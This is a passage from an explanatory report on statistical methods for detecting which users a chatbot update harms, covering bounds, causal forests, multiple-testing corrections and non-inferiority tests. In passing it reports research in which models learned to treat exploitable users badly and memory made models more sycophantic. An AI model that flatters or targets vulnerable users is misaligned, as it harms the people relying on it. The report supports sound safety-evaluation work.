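When the traffic share changes during a test, the company can calculate the difference between the versions for each period with constant shares and then average those differences. In the website example, weighting Friday and Saturday equally gives 1.51% for the old version and 1.75% for the new one, which correctly ranks the new version higher. In Levin's simulation, the same method gives 22.5% for both versions. Levin found that a statistical model with a separate term for each period works about as well. With a chatbot, grouping users by the day they entered the test is better than grouping them by the day they were active, because the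 update may affect when they come back.

Using only the final period is simpler but can leave out heavy users. If every visitor enters the test on their first visit, most of the most frequent visitors will have joined before that period starts, according to Unofficial Google Data Science. A company can avoid the problem by enlarging both arms together. Raising both from the 10% of traffic used in Meta's tests to 20% on the same day would expose more people to the new version without changing the ratio between the arms.

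## Estimating which users an update affects differently

An A/B test can show how much average satisfaction changed within a segment, but not how many people in the segment are worse off, because each user gets only one version. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a test in which half of the users given each version click. The data would be the same whether the update affected nobody or made everyone who clicked under the old version stop and everyone else start.

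Adding users to the test doesn't reveal exactly how many people the update harmed. Fan and Park (2009) explain in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* that the two arms are separate random samples. They show how outcomes are distributed under each version, but not how each person's outcome under one version relates to their outcome under the other. The data do limit how many people the update can have harmed.

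### Between 0% and 17%

Suppose that the share of satisfied users rises from 80% to 83%. Let $h$ be the share of users who would be satisfied with the old version but not with the new one, $g$ the share for whom the reverse is true, and $b$ the share who would be satisfied with both. Then

$$b + h = 80\%, \qquad b + g = 83\%, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = h + 3\% .$$

The harmed share $h$ can be zero, in which case 3% of users gained and nobody lost. It can't be more than 17%, because everyone in this group is dissatisfied with the new version and only 17% of users are. At that extreme, 17% of users lost, 20% gained and 63% were satisfied either way. In general, if $p_0$ is the satisfied share under the old version and $p_1$ the share under the new one,

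$$\max(p_0 - p_1,\ 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(p_0,\ 1 - p_1) .$$

The upper end is implausible because it requires that nobody would be dissatisfied with both versions, and some people are hard to please. If the two ratings were unrelated, $h$ would be 80% of 17%, or 13.6%. The true share is probably lower because people's tastes are fairly stable, but this is a judgement about people that the test can't confirm.

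Ratings with more than two values can reveal more than binary ratings. Suppose that 2% of users give the old version one star, 58% give it four and 40% give it five. Under the new version, 5% give one star, 35% give four and 60% give five. The mean rises from 4.34 to 4.45, but at least 3% of users must be worse off, because 5% now give one star and only 2% would have before. Kallus gives a general formula for such cases, and Fan and Park show how to estimate similar bounds for continuous outcomes.

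### How segments narrow the range

Suppose that satisfaction fell from 80% to 70% in one tenth of users, while the overall figure still rose from 80% to 83%. At least 10% of the users in that group must be worse off, which is 1% of all users. The lower bound on the share of all users who are worse off therefore rises from 0% to 1%, while the upper bound stays at 17%.

The upper bound falls only if some segment was hard to satisfy under both versions. If satisfaction in that tenth had instead fallen from 20% to 10%, at most 20% of its members could be worse off. Satisfaction in the other nine tenths would have risen from 86.7% to 91.1%, so at most 8.9% of them could be worse off. Between 1% and 10% of all users would then be worse off.

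The lower bound equals the total loss in the segments that lost, so finer segments can only raise it. Sampling error can also raise the estimate. Suppose a company divides its users into 100 equal segments, the update affected nobody, and each segment's estimated effect has a standard error of 2 points. About half of the segments will appear to lose, and an analyst who adds up those apparent losses will wrongly conclude that at least 0.8% of users are worse off.

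Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to decide which segments seem to lose and another to measure their losses. If the first step picks the wrong segments, the second gives a lower bound that is too low. This error is safe for a company that wants to prove harm, because it understates the harm.

Kallus tried the method on data from a French experiment that gave unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. Moving people from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who found a job within six months. Without any information about the participants, the data were consistent with the change harming nobody. Once Kallus included their characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero, even after allowing for chance. So although the average improved, the change would have left some people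 without a job that private counselling would have helped them find.

These bounds still don't identify the individuals who lost, and bounds based on satisfaction miss any harm that users like.

### Testing whether effects differ at all

A company can look for signs that an update affects people differently before it knows which segments matter. If the update adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, outcomes will be equally spread out in both arms. If it helps some users and hurts others, the spread will usually change. Cai and Wang (2022), in *A Systematic Paradigm for Detecting, Surfacing, and Characterizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (HTE)*, describe how Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, tests for this:

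$$t = \frac{\ln s_1^2 - \ln s_0^2}{\sqrt{(\kappa_1 - 1)/N_1 + (\kappa_0 - 1)/N_0}} .$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the outcome in each arm, $N$ the number of users, and $\kappa$ the kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are. Values above about 2 or below about −2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

The update from the first section raises 98% of ratings by 0.1 and lowers 2% by 2 points. With 100,000 users per arm, ratings that follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and losses unrelated to the original rating, the variance rises to about 1.086 and $t$ is about 13. The test would easily detect that the update affects users differently, even without data identifying the 2%.

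A test that compares variances could also miss the harmed users completely. If that 2% had originally rated the chatbot about one point higher than everyone else, their losses would leave the variance unchanged. The test is also useless for yes/no outcomes, because their variance depends only on the mean.

False alarms are common with outcomes that have a maximum. Cai and Wang found significant results more often for measures such as the number of active days, since someone who already uses the app every day can't use it on more days. Five-star ratings have the same problem. Snap therefore compares each result with that metric's past results.

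When the test finds a difference, Snap ranks the known user features by how much of the variation in effects each could explain. In one experiment on ad ranking, the top feature was the number of days in the previous week on which someone had viewed a recommended story, but even that explained at most about 19% of the variation. Its top rank made sense because the new version was designed to make better use of that viewing history. People who hadn't viewed any such stories were hardly affected.

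### Differences within segments

The simplest estimate of an update's effect on a segment of users is the segment's mean outcome under the new version minus its mean under the old one. This estimate is easy to explain and often sufficient. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) describes how a team at Snapchat traced a decline in a metric to users who had many snaps to load, and found a serious performance fault affecting them.

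But the company has to choose the segments, and their size matters. Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding ML Decision*, describe a system at Meta that sorts users by one feature at a time and cuts them into equal groups, or into two groups at a threshold. Suppose that the 2% in the example are the heaviest users of the chatbot. The estimated effect on the group with the most use then depends on where the company cuts:

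| Heaviest users compared | Share of them harmed | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 4% | +0.02 |
| Top tenth | 20% | −0.32 |
| Top fiftieth | 100% | −2.00 |

A company that splits its users at the median would conclude that heavy users are doing fine.

Harm may also depend on a combination of features, such as being a teenager and using voice mode at night. Twenty yes/no features produce more than a million combinations, so even in a large test most combinations would contain no users. Testing many segments also produces false findings, which analysts need to correct for.

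Users' features can also change. Yun and colleagues warn against relying on features that drift over time, and Meta's system checks how much each group's membership shifts. Someone who talked to a chatbot for hours during a breakup may count as a heavy user in March and a light one in May. A finding about heavy users in March may then describe people going through a bad month, and a safeguard for a fixed list of accounts would soon protect the wrong people.

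### Separate models for the old and new versions

To use many user features at once, a company can train one model to predict satisfaction among users of the old version and another among users of the new one. It then uses both models to predict the same user's satisfaction, and the difference estimates the update's effect on that user. Conveniently, this works with any prediction method, but it relies on random assignment. *Group Average Treatment Effects for Observational Studies* (2019) points out that the approach is biased with observational data, such as data from users who chose their own version.

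The main weakness of fitting a separate model to each arm is that the models are trained to predict satisfaction rather than the difference the update makes to it. Small errors in the two predictions can easily be larger than that difference. Yun and colleagues note that performance can suffer when one arm is much larger than the other, which is normal early in a release.

For example, suppose 80% of users mostly chat casually and 20% mostly ask about health. Satisfaction is 90% among casual users and 60% among health users under both versions, so the update has no effect. The model fitted to the old version has data from 99% of users and learns this pattern. The model fitted to the new version has too little data to learn it and predicts the overall average, 84%, for everyone. Comparing the two models' predictions would make it seem that the update lowered satisfaction by 6 percentage points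 among casual users and raised it by 24 among health users.

### Correcting the models with real outcomes

A doubly robust score corrects such errors by using what each user actually did. Let $\hat\mu_1(x)$ and $\hat\mu_0(x)$ be the two models' predictions for a user with features $x$, and let $e$ be the share of users who get the new version. $W$ is 1 for a user of the new version and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is the user's actual outcome. The score is

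$$\hat\mu_1(x) - \hat\mu_0(x) + \frac{W}{e}\big(Y - \hat\mu_1(x)\big) - \frac{1-W}{1-e}\big(Y - \hat\mu_0(x)\big) .$$

The first part is the predicted effect. The rest is the prediction error for the version the user got, scaled up because that error can be observed only for users who got that version. In the example, the predicted effect on people with health questions is +24 points, but those who get the new version are 24 points less satisfied than the model for that version predicts. They are only 1% of the group, so their errors are divided by 1%. This makes the average correction across the group −24 points and the estimated effect zero, which is the correct value.

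The method is called doubly robust because the average comes out right if either the outcome models or the assigned shares are right. In an A/B test the company sets the shares, so they are always right. Good models still help by reducing the noise. With only 1% of users in the new arm, a single satisfied health user there gets a score of +16 and a dissatisfied one −84, even though the true effect must be between −1 and +1. The average of many scores is useful, but the company can learn almost nothing about one person from that person's score.

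Kallus divides the users into several parts, often five, and scores each part with models trained on the others. If the models were trained on the same users they score, they would be fitted to the outcomes they are supposed to predict, and their errors would look too small. The company can then average the scores within any segment or train another model to predict them from users' features.

### Causal forests

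A causal forest derives the segments from the data. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, build it from many decision trees. Each tree splits users in two by one feature, such as whether they sent more than 50 messages last week, then keeps splitting the resulting groups. The final groups are its leaves. The estimated effect in a leaf is the difference in mean outcome between its users in the two arms.

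The tree chooses each division to make the estimated effects on the two sides as different as possible, while penalising very uneven splits. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, write the rule as

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{(n_1+n_2)^2}\,(\hat\tau_1 - \hat\tau_2)^2 ,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of users on each side and $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2$ the estimated effects. A split that separates the harmed 2% from everyone else has a value of 0.02 × 0.98 × 2.1² = 0.086. A split into two equal age groups whose effects differ by 0.2 has a value of only 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the tree would separate the 2% first. It can do this only if some feature identifies them.

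The same search also finds differences that are only chance. Suppose a tree is fitted to 10,000 users, half in each arm, with 1,000 candidate features that are unrelated to the update's effect and each split the users into equal halves. For the feature with the largest estimated difference, the effects in the two halves will typically appear to differ by about 0.13 points, more than twice the average effect of 0.058 in the example.

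Wager and Athey therefore use what they call honest trees:

1. Draw a random subsample of the users and divide it in half.
2. Use the outcomes in one half to decide where to split.
3. Use the outcomes in the other half to estimate the effect in each leaf.
4. Repeat this for many trees and average their estimates for each kind of user.

If a split chosen with one half of a tree's data was due to luck, the half used to estimate effects is unlikely to show the same difference. Each user's data can help choose splits in some trees and estimate effects in others, so the forest as a whole doesn't discard half the data.

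Wager and Athey prove that, under certain conditions, a causal forest gives valid confidence intervals in large samples. One condition is that average outcomes change gradually with users' features. A chatbot may not meet this condition if, for instance, its protections for minors end at 18 and the update changes those protections. The forest's estimates would then mix together the effects on 17- and 18-year-olds.

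A tree also can't isolate the effect on a very small group, because estimating that effect requires group members in both arms. If 0.01% of users are at risk, a subsample of 10,000 contains only one of them on average.

Honest estimation leaves each tree with less data for finding the right splits. Hou and Fernández-Loría compared forests with and without it on 7,500 benchmark datasets. In the worst cases, honest forests needed 27% more data to predict individual effects equally well. They did relatively well when the differences in effects were small or hard to detect. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) finds no general agreement on when to use honest trees, and cites simulations of randomised trials in which ordinary trees did better.

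If the company wants to give each user the version that suits them best, accuracy matters most, and it can try both kinds of tree. If it wants to know whether the update hurt a particular group, ordinary trees are risky because they tend to exaggerate differences, so groups with below-average effects will look worse off than they are. A company that uses them should measure the effect on that group again with other users.

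### Checking the result on new users

A company can check an ordinary prediction, such as whether someone will return tomorrow, by waiting to see what happens. Nobody can check a predicted effect on one person this way, but the company can check whether the predicted effects are right on average for groups of people. In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017), Chernozhukov and co-authors proposed a way to do this that works with any prediction method.

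The company randomly sets aside half of the users, trains its model on the others, and predicts the effect for everyone it set aside. It uses these predictions only to sort the people it set aside into, say, five equal groups, from the lowest predicted effect to the highest. It then measures the effect in each group by comparing the two arms of the randomised experiment.

In the running example, suppose the company sets aside 50,000 users per arm. The table shows the true effect in each group if the model ranks users at random, if it places half of the harmed users in the bottom fifth, and if it places all of them there.

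| Group | Random ranking | Half found | All found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | +0.058 | −0.005 | −0.110 |
| Each other fifth (average) | +0.058 | +0.074 | +0.100 |

Each group has 10,000 users per arm, so its measured effect has a standard error of about 0.014, which is small enough for the company to distinguish these cases easily. But in the middle column, the update seems to have no effect on the bottom fifth, even though one in twenty of its members has lost 2 points. Adding a smaller group at the bottom is therefore worthwhile. If the model ranked everyone perfectly, the lowest 2% would show an effect of −2.0 with a standard error of about 0.045.

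*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) studies how precisely randomised experiments can estimate the effect in each group, without assuming that the measured effects rise from one group to the next. If the group with the lowest predictions gained the most, the company shouldn't trust the ranking. If all five groups gained about equally, the model found no useful pattern in the features it had, but the update may still have harmed people whom those features don't distinguish.

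The next step is to compare the groups' characteristics. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) describes this as a way to find out how people with large effects differ from those with small ones. If 40% of the bottom fifth use voice mode but 10% of the others do, the company has a good reason to examine voice conversations. But this doesn't show that voice mode caused the harm, since voice users may also be older or lonelier.

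The result can depend on which users end up in each half. The company should therefore repeat the procedure with many random divisions and combine the results. Otherwise, someone could keep redividing the users until the results no longer showed a harmed group.

### How Snap predicts users' responses

*A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes such predictions for hundreds of millions of Snapchat users every week. Its main use is to estimate how much seeing an ad increases someone's chance of buying something or doing whatever else the advertiser wants.

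Snap pools data from many randomised experiments and uses about 1,000 features per user. It trains separate neural networks to predict outcomes for people who could see the ads and people who couldn't, partly because using separate models is easy to explain to colleagues. Snap updates the models weekly with data from newly finished experiments.

To compare models, Snap sorts the users in an experiment by predicted effect and measures how quickly the total gain builds up from the top of the list. A higher score means that the users with the highest predictions responded more. On 160 experiments, the average score was 0.48 when Snap trained on unfiltered experiments from the last 90 days. It rose to 0.56 when Snap kept only experiments with large average effects and more than 10,000 users in the control group. Each score has a margin of error of 0.06, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

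The evidence for Snap's preferred type of neural network is weaker. In 35 experiments, that network scored 0.59 and its rivals scored 0.51 and 0.50, with margins of error of about 0.1. Shi and colleagues also report that using the predictions to choose who sees an ad improved important business metrics by six times what Snap generally considers significant, but they don't name the metrics or give the figures.

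A second set of models deals more directly with harm. Snap withheld certain kinds of ads from some users and measured how much more they used the app than people who saw the ads. It then trained 18 models to predict whose use the ads would reduce most. These ranked users about 20% better than chance. Snap could use such predictions to show fewer ads to people who would otherwise use the app less.

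The system would still need large changes before it could check chatbot updates. Snap gets better results by training on experiments with large average effects, but an update that helps many people and harms a few may have an average effect close to zero. Pooling experiments works for ads because ad campaigns are much alike, but chatbot updates differ more. A model that has learned who dislikes longer answers might be no use for predicting who becomes dependent on a warmer chatbot.

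### What is different about chatbots

None of the applications described in this section concerns a chatbot update. The closest is Han and colleagues' breakdown of hearts by type of use for Meta's chatbot, but it compares averages and doesn't search for affected users. The methods used in these applications should also work for chatbots, with some adjustments.

Much of what a company knows about its chatbot's users is in the text of their conversations. To be used as a feature, the text must come from before the test. The company can have a model label it, for example by whether someone mentioned being lonely, or convert it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Labels are easy to understand but capture only what someone thought to look for. An embedding might pick up a trait like the favourite colour that identified exploitable users in the experiments by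 Williams and colleagues. But if a forest splits on whether the 417th number is above 0.2, no one can tell from the split what those users have in common. Someone would have to read a sample of conversations from the worst-affected group, which raises privacy problems.

Few people leave ratings, so the outcome is often another model's judgement of the answers. This judge may make different mistakes with different versions of the chatbot. Suppose the share of bad answers in a segment rises from 10% to 12%, but the judge detects 80% of the old version's bad answers and only 60% of the new one's, because the new version is politer. The measured share then falls from 8% to 7.2%, and the update looks like an improvement.

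The idea behind the doubly robust score also helps here. If people review 1,000 random answers from each arm of that segment, they should find that the judge missed about 2% of answers in one arm and 4.8% in the other. Adding these to the judge's figures gives the correct rates of 10% and 12%. The reviews contribute a standard error of about 0.8 points to the difference, so the rise of 2 points would probably be detectable. A single correction for all users wouldn't be enough if the judge makes more mistakes in some segments, for instance with teenagers' slang.

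No user is seen under both versions, but a company can compare the versions' answers by giving both the same 10,000 messages and having each pair of answers judged. If the old answer was good and the new one bad in 5% of pairs, and the reverse was true in 8%, the company can estimate that 5% of answers got worse, instead of only giving a range of 0% to 17%. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time, so the company should also run the old version twice on these messages. If a good answer is followed by a bad one in 4% of those pairs, most of the 5% is ordinary variation. Like other tests on fixed messages, this comparison can't show how people would have reacted.

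Giving the same person the old version one week and the new one the next is not a reliable way to measure the update's effect on that person. A chatbot with memory may carry what it stored in the first week into the second, so the two versions would start with different information about the user. Even in an ordinary A/B test, the update's effect may grow as each version stores its own notes on the user.

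Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile can make some models much more sycophantic, so a company should check whether an update affects people with and without memory differently. Simply comparing the two groups wouldn't show whether memory is responsible, because people who leave it switched on may differ in other ways. Instead, the company could recruit people who agree to have memory on or off, then randomly assign both their memory setting and their chatbot version. The test should run long enough for the chatbot to accumulate memories. The company should then subtract the update's effect without memory from its effect with memory.

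## False findings when many segments are compared

A company that compares 20 segments on five metrics runs 100 tests. Suppose that the update changed nothing. At the usual 5% level, each test still has a 5% chance of reporting an effect, so the company should expect about five false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\% .$$

About half of the false findings will look like harms and half like gains.

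The metrics usually aren't independent, since people who rate a chatbot highly also tend to come back. If all five always moved together, there would effectively be only 20 tests, and the chance of at least one false finding would fall to 64%. The expected number of false findings would still be five, because a segment that failed on one metric by chance would fail on all five. So if teenagers seem to do worse on all five metrics, all five results may come from the same chance variation.

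### Aspirin and star signs

A famous warning about such comparisons comes from ISIS-2, a medical trial that gave about 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack either aspirin or a placebo for a month. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, reports 804 vascular deaths among 8,587 patients assigned aspirin and 1,016 among 8,600 assigned the placebo, a 23% reduction that chance can't plausibly explain. The Lancet's editors wanted a table of results for different kinds of patients. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the researchers agreed on condition that the table's first line compared patients by star sign.

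| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, but it seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns. Each sign had roughly 1,430 patients, so if aspirin helps everyone equally, we should expect about 85 deaths per sign without it and 67 with it. Chance can easily reverse a gap of 18 deaths, and at least one sign would show no benefit in about 55% of such trials.

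An update that helps all users equally can therefore seem to harm some segments. Peto's main advice is to trust the overall result more than the apparent result in any one subgroup. That is sensible for aspirin, because nobody has a good reason to think that star signs affect how it works. It is riskier for a chatbot, because the training experiments show that a model can learn to treat some users well and others badly.

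### Choices made after seeing the data

Even an analyst who runs a single test can have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, imagine a study of how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appeared only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would seem to confirm the theory, so the real chance of a false confirmation is higher than 5%, even though the researcher ran only one test and did nothing dishonest.

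A chatbot team that suspects an update of harming lonely users has similar freedom. It could define lonely users as people who write at night, mention a breakup or use the chatbot for companionship. If there are ten reasonable definitions and the team picks the one with the most striking result, its chance of a false finding can reach 40%. A team eager to release the update can also pick a definition that hides a real harm.

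The remedy is to preregister the analysis by recording the segment definition, the metric and the test before anyone sees the results. Gelman and Loken say they have often thought of important patterns only after seeing the data, and they don't object to looking for unexpected ones. But the usual error rates don't apply to a pattern found that way.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of a false finding by the number of tests. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the update had no effect. With 100 tests and an accepted chance of 5%, a finding counts only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings at 5% or less, however the tests are related.

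The correction makes the company miss more real harms. If it had an 80% chance of detecting a particular harm at the 5% level, it has only a 25% chance after the correction, and it needs about 2.4 times as many users to get back to 80%. TGA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, describes the correction as splitting the permitted error among the tests. The shares needn't be equal. A company could allow 0.8% for each of five safety tests and divide the remaining 1% among the other 95.

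The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts some false findings but limits their share. The company sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and chooses the share $q$ of false findings it will tolerate on average. It then finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q ,$$

and accepts the findings from rank 1 to $k$. Here are invented results for 100 tests with $q$ = 10%:

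| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.005 |

If all later p-values are above their limits, the company accepts four findings. The third counts even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the fourth meets its limit. With the Bonferroni correction, the company would accept only the first.

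The limits get looser as findings accumulate. If an update clearly shortens answers in all 20 segments, those 20 findings raise the limit for the next finding from 0.001 to 0.021, and a doubtful result about self-harm may then pass. Safety metrics should therefore be tested in a separate procedure. The guarantee requires tests that are independent or related in certain ways. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) develops a version for large numbers of related metrics.

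In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi adapt the procedure to the search for segments in A/B tests at Snap. They first give each user a score,

$$Y^* = Y \times \frac{W - e}{e(1-e)} ,$$

where, as in the doubly robust score, $Y$ is the outcome, $W$ is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and $e$ is the new version's share of users. In an evenly split test, a rating of 4 becomes +8 under the new version and −8 under the old. The mean score in a segment estimates the segment effect. The analyst subtracts the average treatment effect from every score, tests whether each segment's mean differs from zero, and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values.

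With five-star ratings, these scores are needlessly noisy. If ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a segment effect is about four times as large as in a direct comparison of the two arms. Subtracting 4 from every rating before calculating the scores removes the extra noise.

When Xie and colleagues simulated 30 segments with no real effects, uncorrected tests flagged three of them. Their corrected method kept the share of false findings below the chosen level in simulations with separate segments, and found more of the real differences than the Bonferroni correction did. This method can fail when features overlap, as country and type of phone do. For overlapping features, they use another method that adds an artificial copy of each feature and selects a feature only if it clearly predicts the effect better than its copy does.

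### One significant segment and one that isn't

Suppose that an update lowers teenagers' ratings by 0.25 points and adults' by 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the result for teenagers is statistically significant, so a report might conclude that the update harms teenagers but not adults. But chance could easily produce the 0.15-point difference between the two effects, because the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2} \approx 0.14$. The numbers are rescaled from an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (Gelman, 2005), which calls this mistake surprisingly common.

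*Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* shows how to avoid a false finding. In a trial of healthy older people, aspirin did not significantly reduce strokes caused by blocked arteries. Among those aged 85 or over, 14 people on aspirin and 24 on placebo had such a stroke, a barely significant reduction. But the difference in effect between age groups was not significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers discounted the finding.

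Testing the difference between segments can take far more users than testing the average effect. The figure of 16 times as many, from the first section, assumes that the difference is half as large as the average effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) adds that a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many users. A difference twice as large, which arises when one half of users gets all the benefit, takes no more users than the average effect does. When the difference is half the size of the average effect, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. If the test does detect a difference, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

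A company often doesn't need this test to decide whether to release an update. A loss of 0.25 points among teenagers is worrying whether or not adults lost as much. The difference matters more for choosing a remedy, because a fix for teenagers alone would be wrong if the update harmed adults too.

### When missing a harm is the worse mistake

All of these corrections protect against false alarms, but they also make real harm easier to miss. Suppose that 2% of answers in conversations about suicide are bad, and an update raises this by half, to 3%. With 1,000 such conversations in each arm, an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect the increase only 30% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, it would detect the increase only 2% of the time.

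A company can reduce this risk by accepting more false alarms. Suppose that ten of 100 updates cause this harm and the rest have no effect. The ordinary test would catch three of the harmful updates and wrongly flag about two harmless ones. Testing only for harm, at a 20% significance level, would catch seven and wrongly flag 18. The looser test therefore catches four more harmful updates but raises about 16 more false alarms, so it is better if missing one harmful update is worse than about four false alarms. A false alarm may mean a week's delay and some work for clinicians, and it seems reasonable to accept four of them to avoid missing one increase in dangerous answers about suicide.

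### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so the company releases an update only if the data rule out a deterioration larger than the most it would tolerate, called the margin. In the examples below, the old version gives 2% bad answers and the margin is an increase of 0.5 percentage points. The company requires the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the increase to be below 0.5 points.

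| Conversations per arm | Measured increase | 90% interval | Significant harm? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | +0.4 | +0.1 to +0.7 | Yes | Not shown |
| 100,000 | +0.2 | +0.1 to +0.3 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary test gives the same result for the first two rows, but only the second is evidence of safety. If the update makes no difference, the company needs about 9,700 conversations per arm for an 80% chance of passing. This gives a company that wants to release an update a reason to run a large test, whereas an ordinary test for harm is more likely to find none if it is small.

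The last row shows a harm that is almost certainly real but within the margin. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe a rule at Spotify that would stop such an update. It recommends releasing a change only if at least one target metric improves significantly, all guardrail metrics stay within their margins, no metric gets significantly worse and the experiment itself passes its checks. For a change meant to increase music listening, one guardrail might be the time people spend on podcasts. A chatbot company could set margins for segments in the same way.

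An update must pass every guardrail, so adding more guardrails doesn't make a harmful update more likely to be released. Schultzberg and colleagues show that these tests therefore don't need a stricter significance level. But each added guardrail gives a harmless update another chance to fail. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten less than 11% of the time. To keep an 80% chance of releasing a good update with ten guardrails and one target metric, the update needs about a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes roughly 2.3 times as many users.

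No formula can set the margin. If people have 100,000 conversations about suicide a week, an increase of 0.5 percentage points means 500 more bad ones each week, and someone has to decide whether any benefit elsewhere justifies that. Ten updates that each add 0.3 points could all pass and together raise the rate from 2% to 5%, so the company should also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

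### A short list, a wide search and a repeat test

A workable compromise is to choose perhaps five safety segments before the test, such as minors, people who show signs of suicidal thoughts and the heaviest users. The company records each segment's definition, metric and margin. "Heavy user" needs an exact cut-off, such as the top 2% by messages in the previous month. RAPS's *European Regulatory Roundup* reports that the European Medicines Agency, in draft guidance, similarly asks drug companies to specify in advance any subgroups they plan to use for claims about safety or efficacy.

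Peto would allow only one such subgroup, with the direction of the expected difference stated in advance, and warns that testing even a few can give seriously wrong answers. With non-inferiority tests, however, the extra errors from a longer list mostly delay harmless updates. These delays are a good reason to keep the list short, but not to limit it to one subgroup.

The company can then search all other segments with a lenient limit and treat any harms it finds as leads. If the update has no effect, 100 uncorrected tests will produce about 2.5 false harms. Retesting each one on new users at a 5% level would leave about one false harm for every eight such updates. The retest should be large enough to detect the smallest harm that matters. A retest sized to the first estimate, which is probably exaggerated, may be too small to confirm a real harm.

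Aspirin research again shows why it is worth repeating a test. A later analysis of past trials suggested that low doses prevented disease only in people weighing under 70 kg. Two new trials found no such difference, and in one the trend was in the opposite direction, according to a commentary republished by NATAP, a patient advocacy group. But if the possible harm is severe, a company shouldn't keep exposing people to it to confirm the finding. It can hold back the update and first compare both versions on prepared conversations.

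The main objection to a fixed list is that it covers only the groups someone thought of. In one of Snap's experiments, a new layout did worse than average in English-speaking countries and better elsewhere. The team realised only after seeing this that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed good content in English. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress in March 2025, so a list it had written then might well have left out people with delusions.

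The wide search addresses this problem well when the company has recorded the relevant feature, as Snap had with country. The company can then add a confirmed finding to the fixed list for the next update. But the search will still miss very small groups and groups that no recorded feature identifies, so the company also needs people to read complaints and randomly chosen conversations.

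## Measuring rare and severe harms

When a company doesn't know which users an update might hurt, it can use tail measures, which are metrics that describe the worst outcomes in a distribution, to compare the two versions regardless of who had those outcomes. Tail measures differ in what they leave out, and the company still needs to count serious harms directly whichever one it uses.

### Comparing low percentiles

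Engineers already use tail measures for speed. *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical websites whose pages take half a second to load on average. One loads every page in half a second. The other loads 90% of its pages instantly and the rest in five seconds, so its users often have to wait. LinkedIn therefore compares versions by their median loading time and by the 90th percentile, the time that only the slowest tenth of page views exceed.

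For satisfaction, the low end of the distribution matters, but a low percentile can miss an increase in the worst ratings. Suppose 2% of users give the old version one star and 10% give it two. The fifth percentile is then two stars, and it stays at two stars if an update doubles the share of one-star ratings to 4%.

A finer scale helps only a little. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the update that raises 98% of ratings by 0.1 points and lowers 2% by 2 points reduces the fifth percentile by 0.03 points and the first percentile by 0.21. Looking at many percentiles is therefore safer, and *CONQ* (2020) describes a method from Snap that estimates the effect and its uncertainty at any number of them at once.

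Treating one person's page views as independent gives misleading results for percentiles too. At LinkedIn, it typically made the standard error 74% too small and raised the rate of false alarms from 5% to 61%. Resampling members, with each member's page views kept together, corrects this but took days on LinkedIn's data. Liu and colleagues derived a faster formula, and in 242 real experiments its results differed from those of resampling by more than 5% in only about 2% of cases.

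Even a full set of percentiles can't show what happened to individuals. Suppose ten users have satisfaction scores of 1 to 10. An update cuts the happiest user's score from 10 to 2 and raises everyone else's by 2. The new scores run from 2 to 11, so every percentile is one point higher, even though one user's score fell by eight points.

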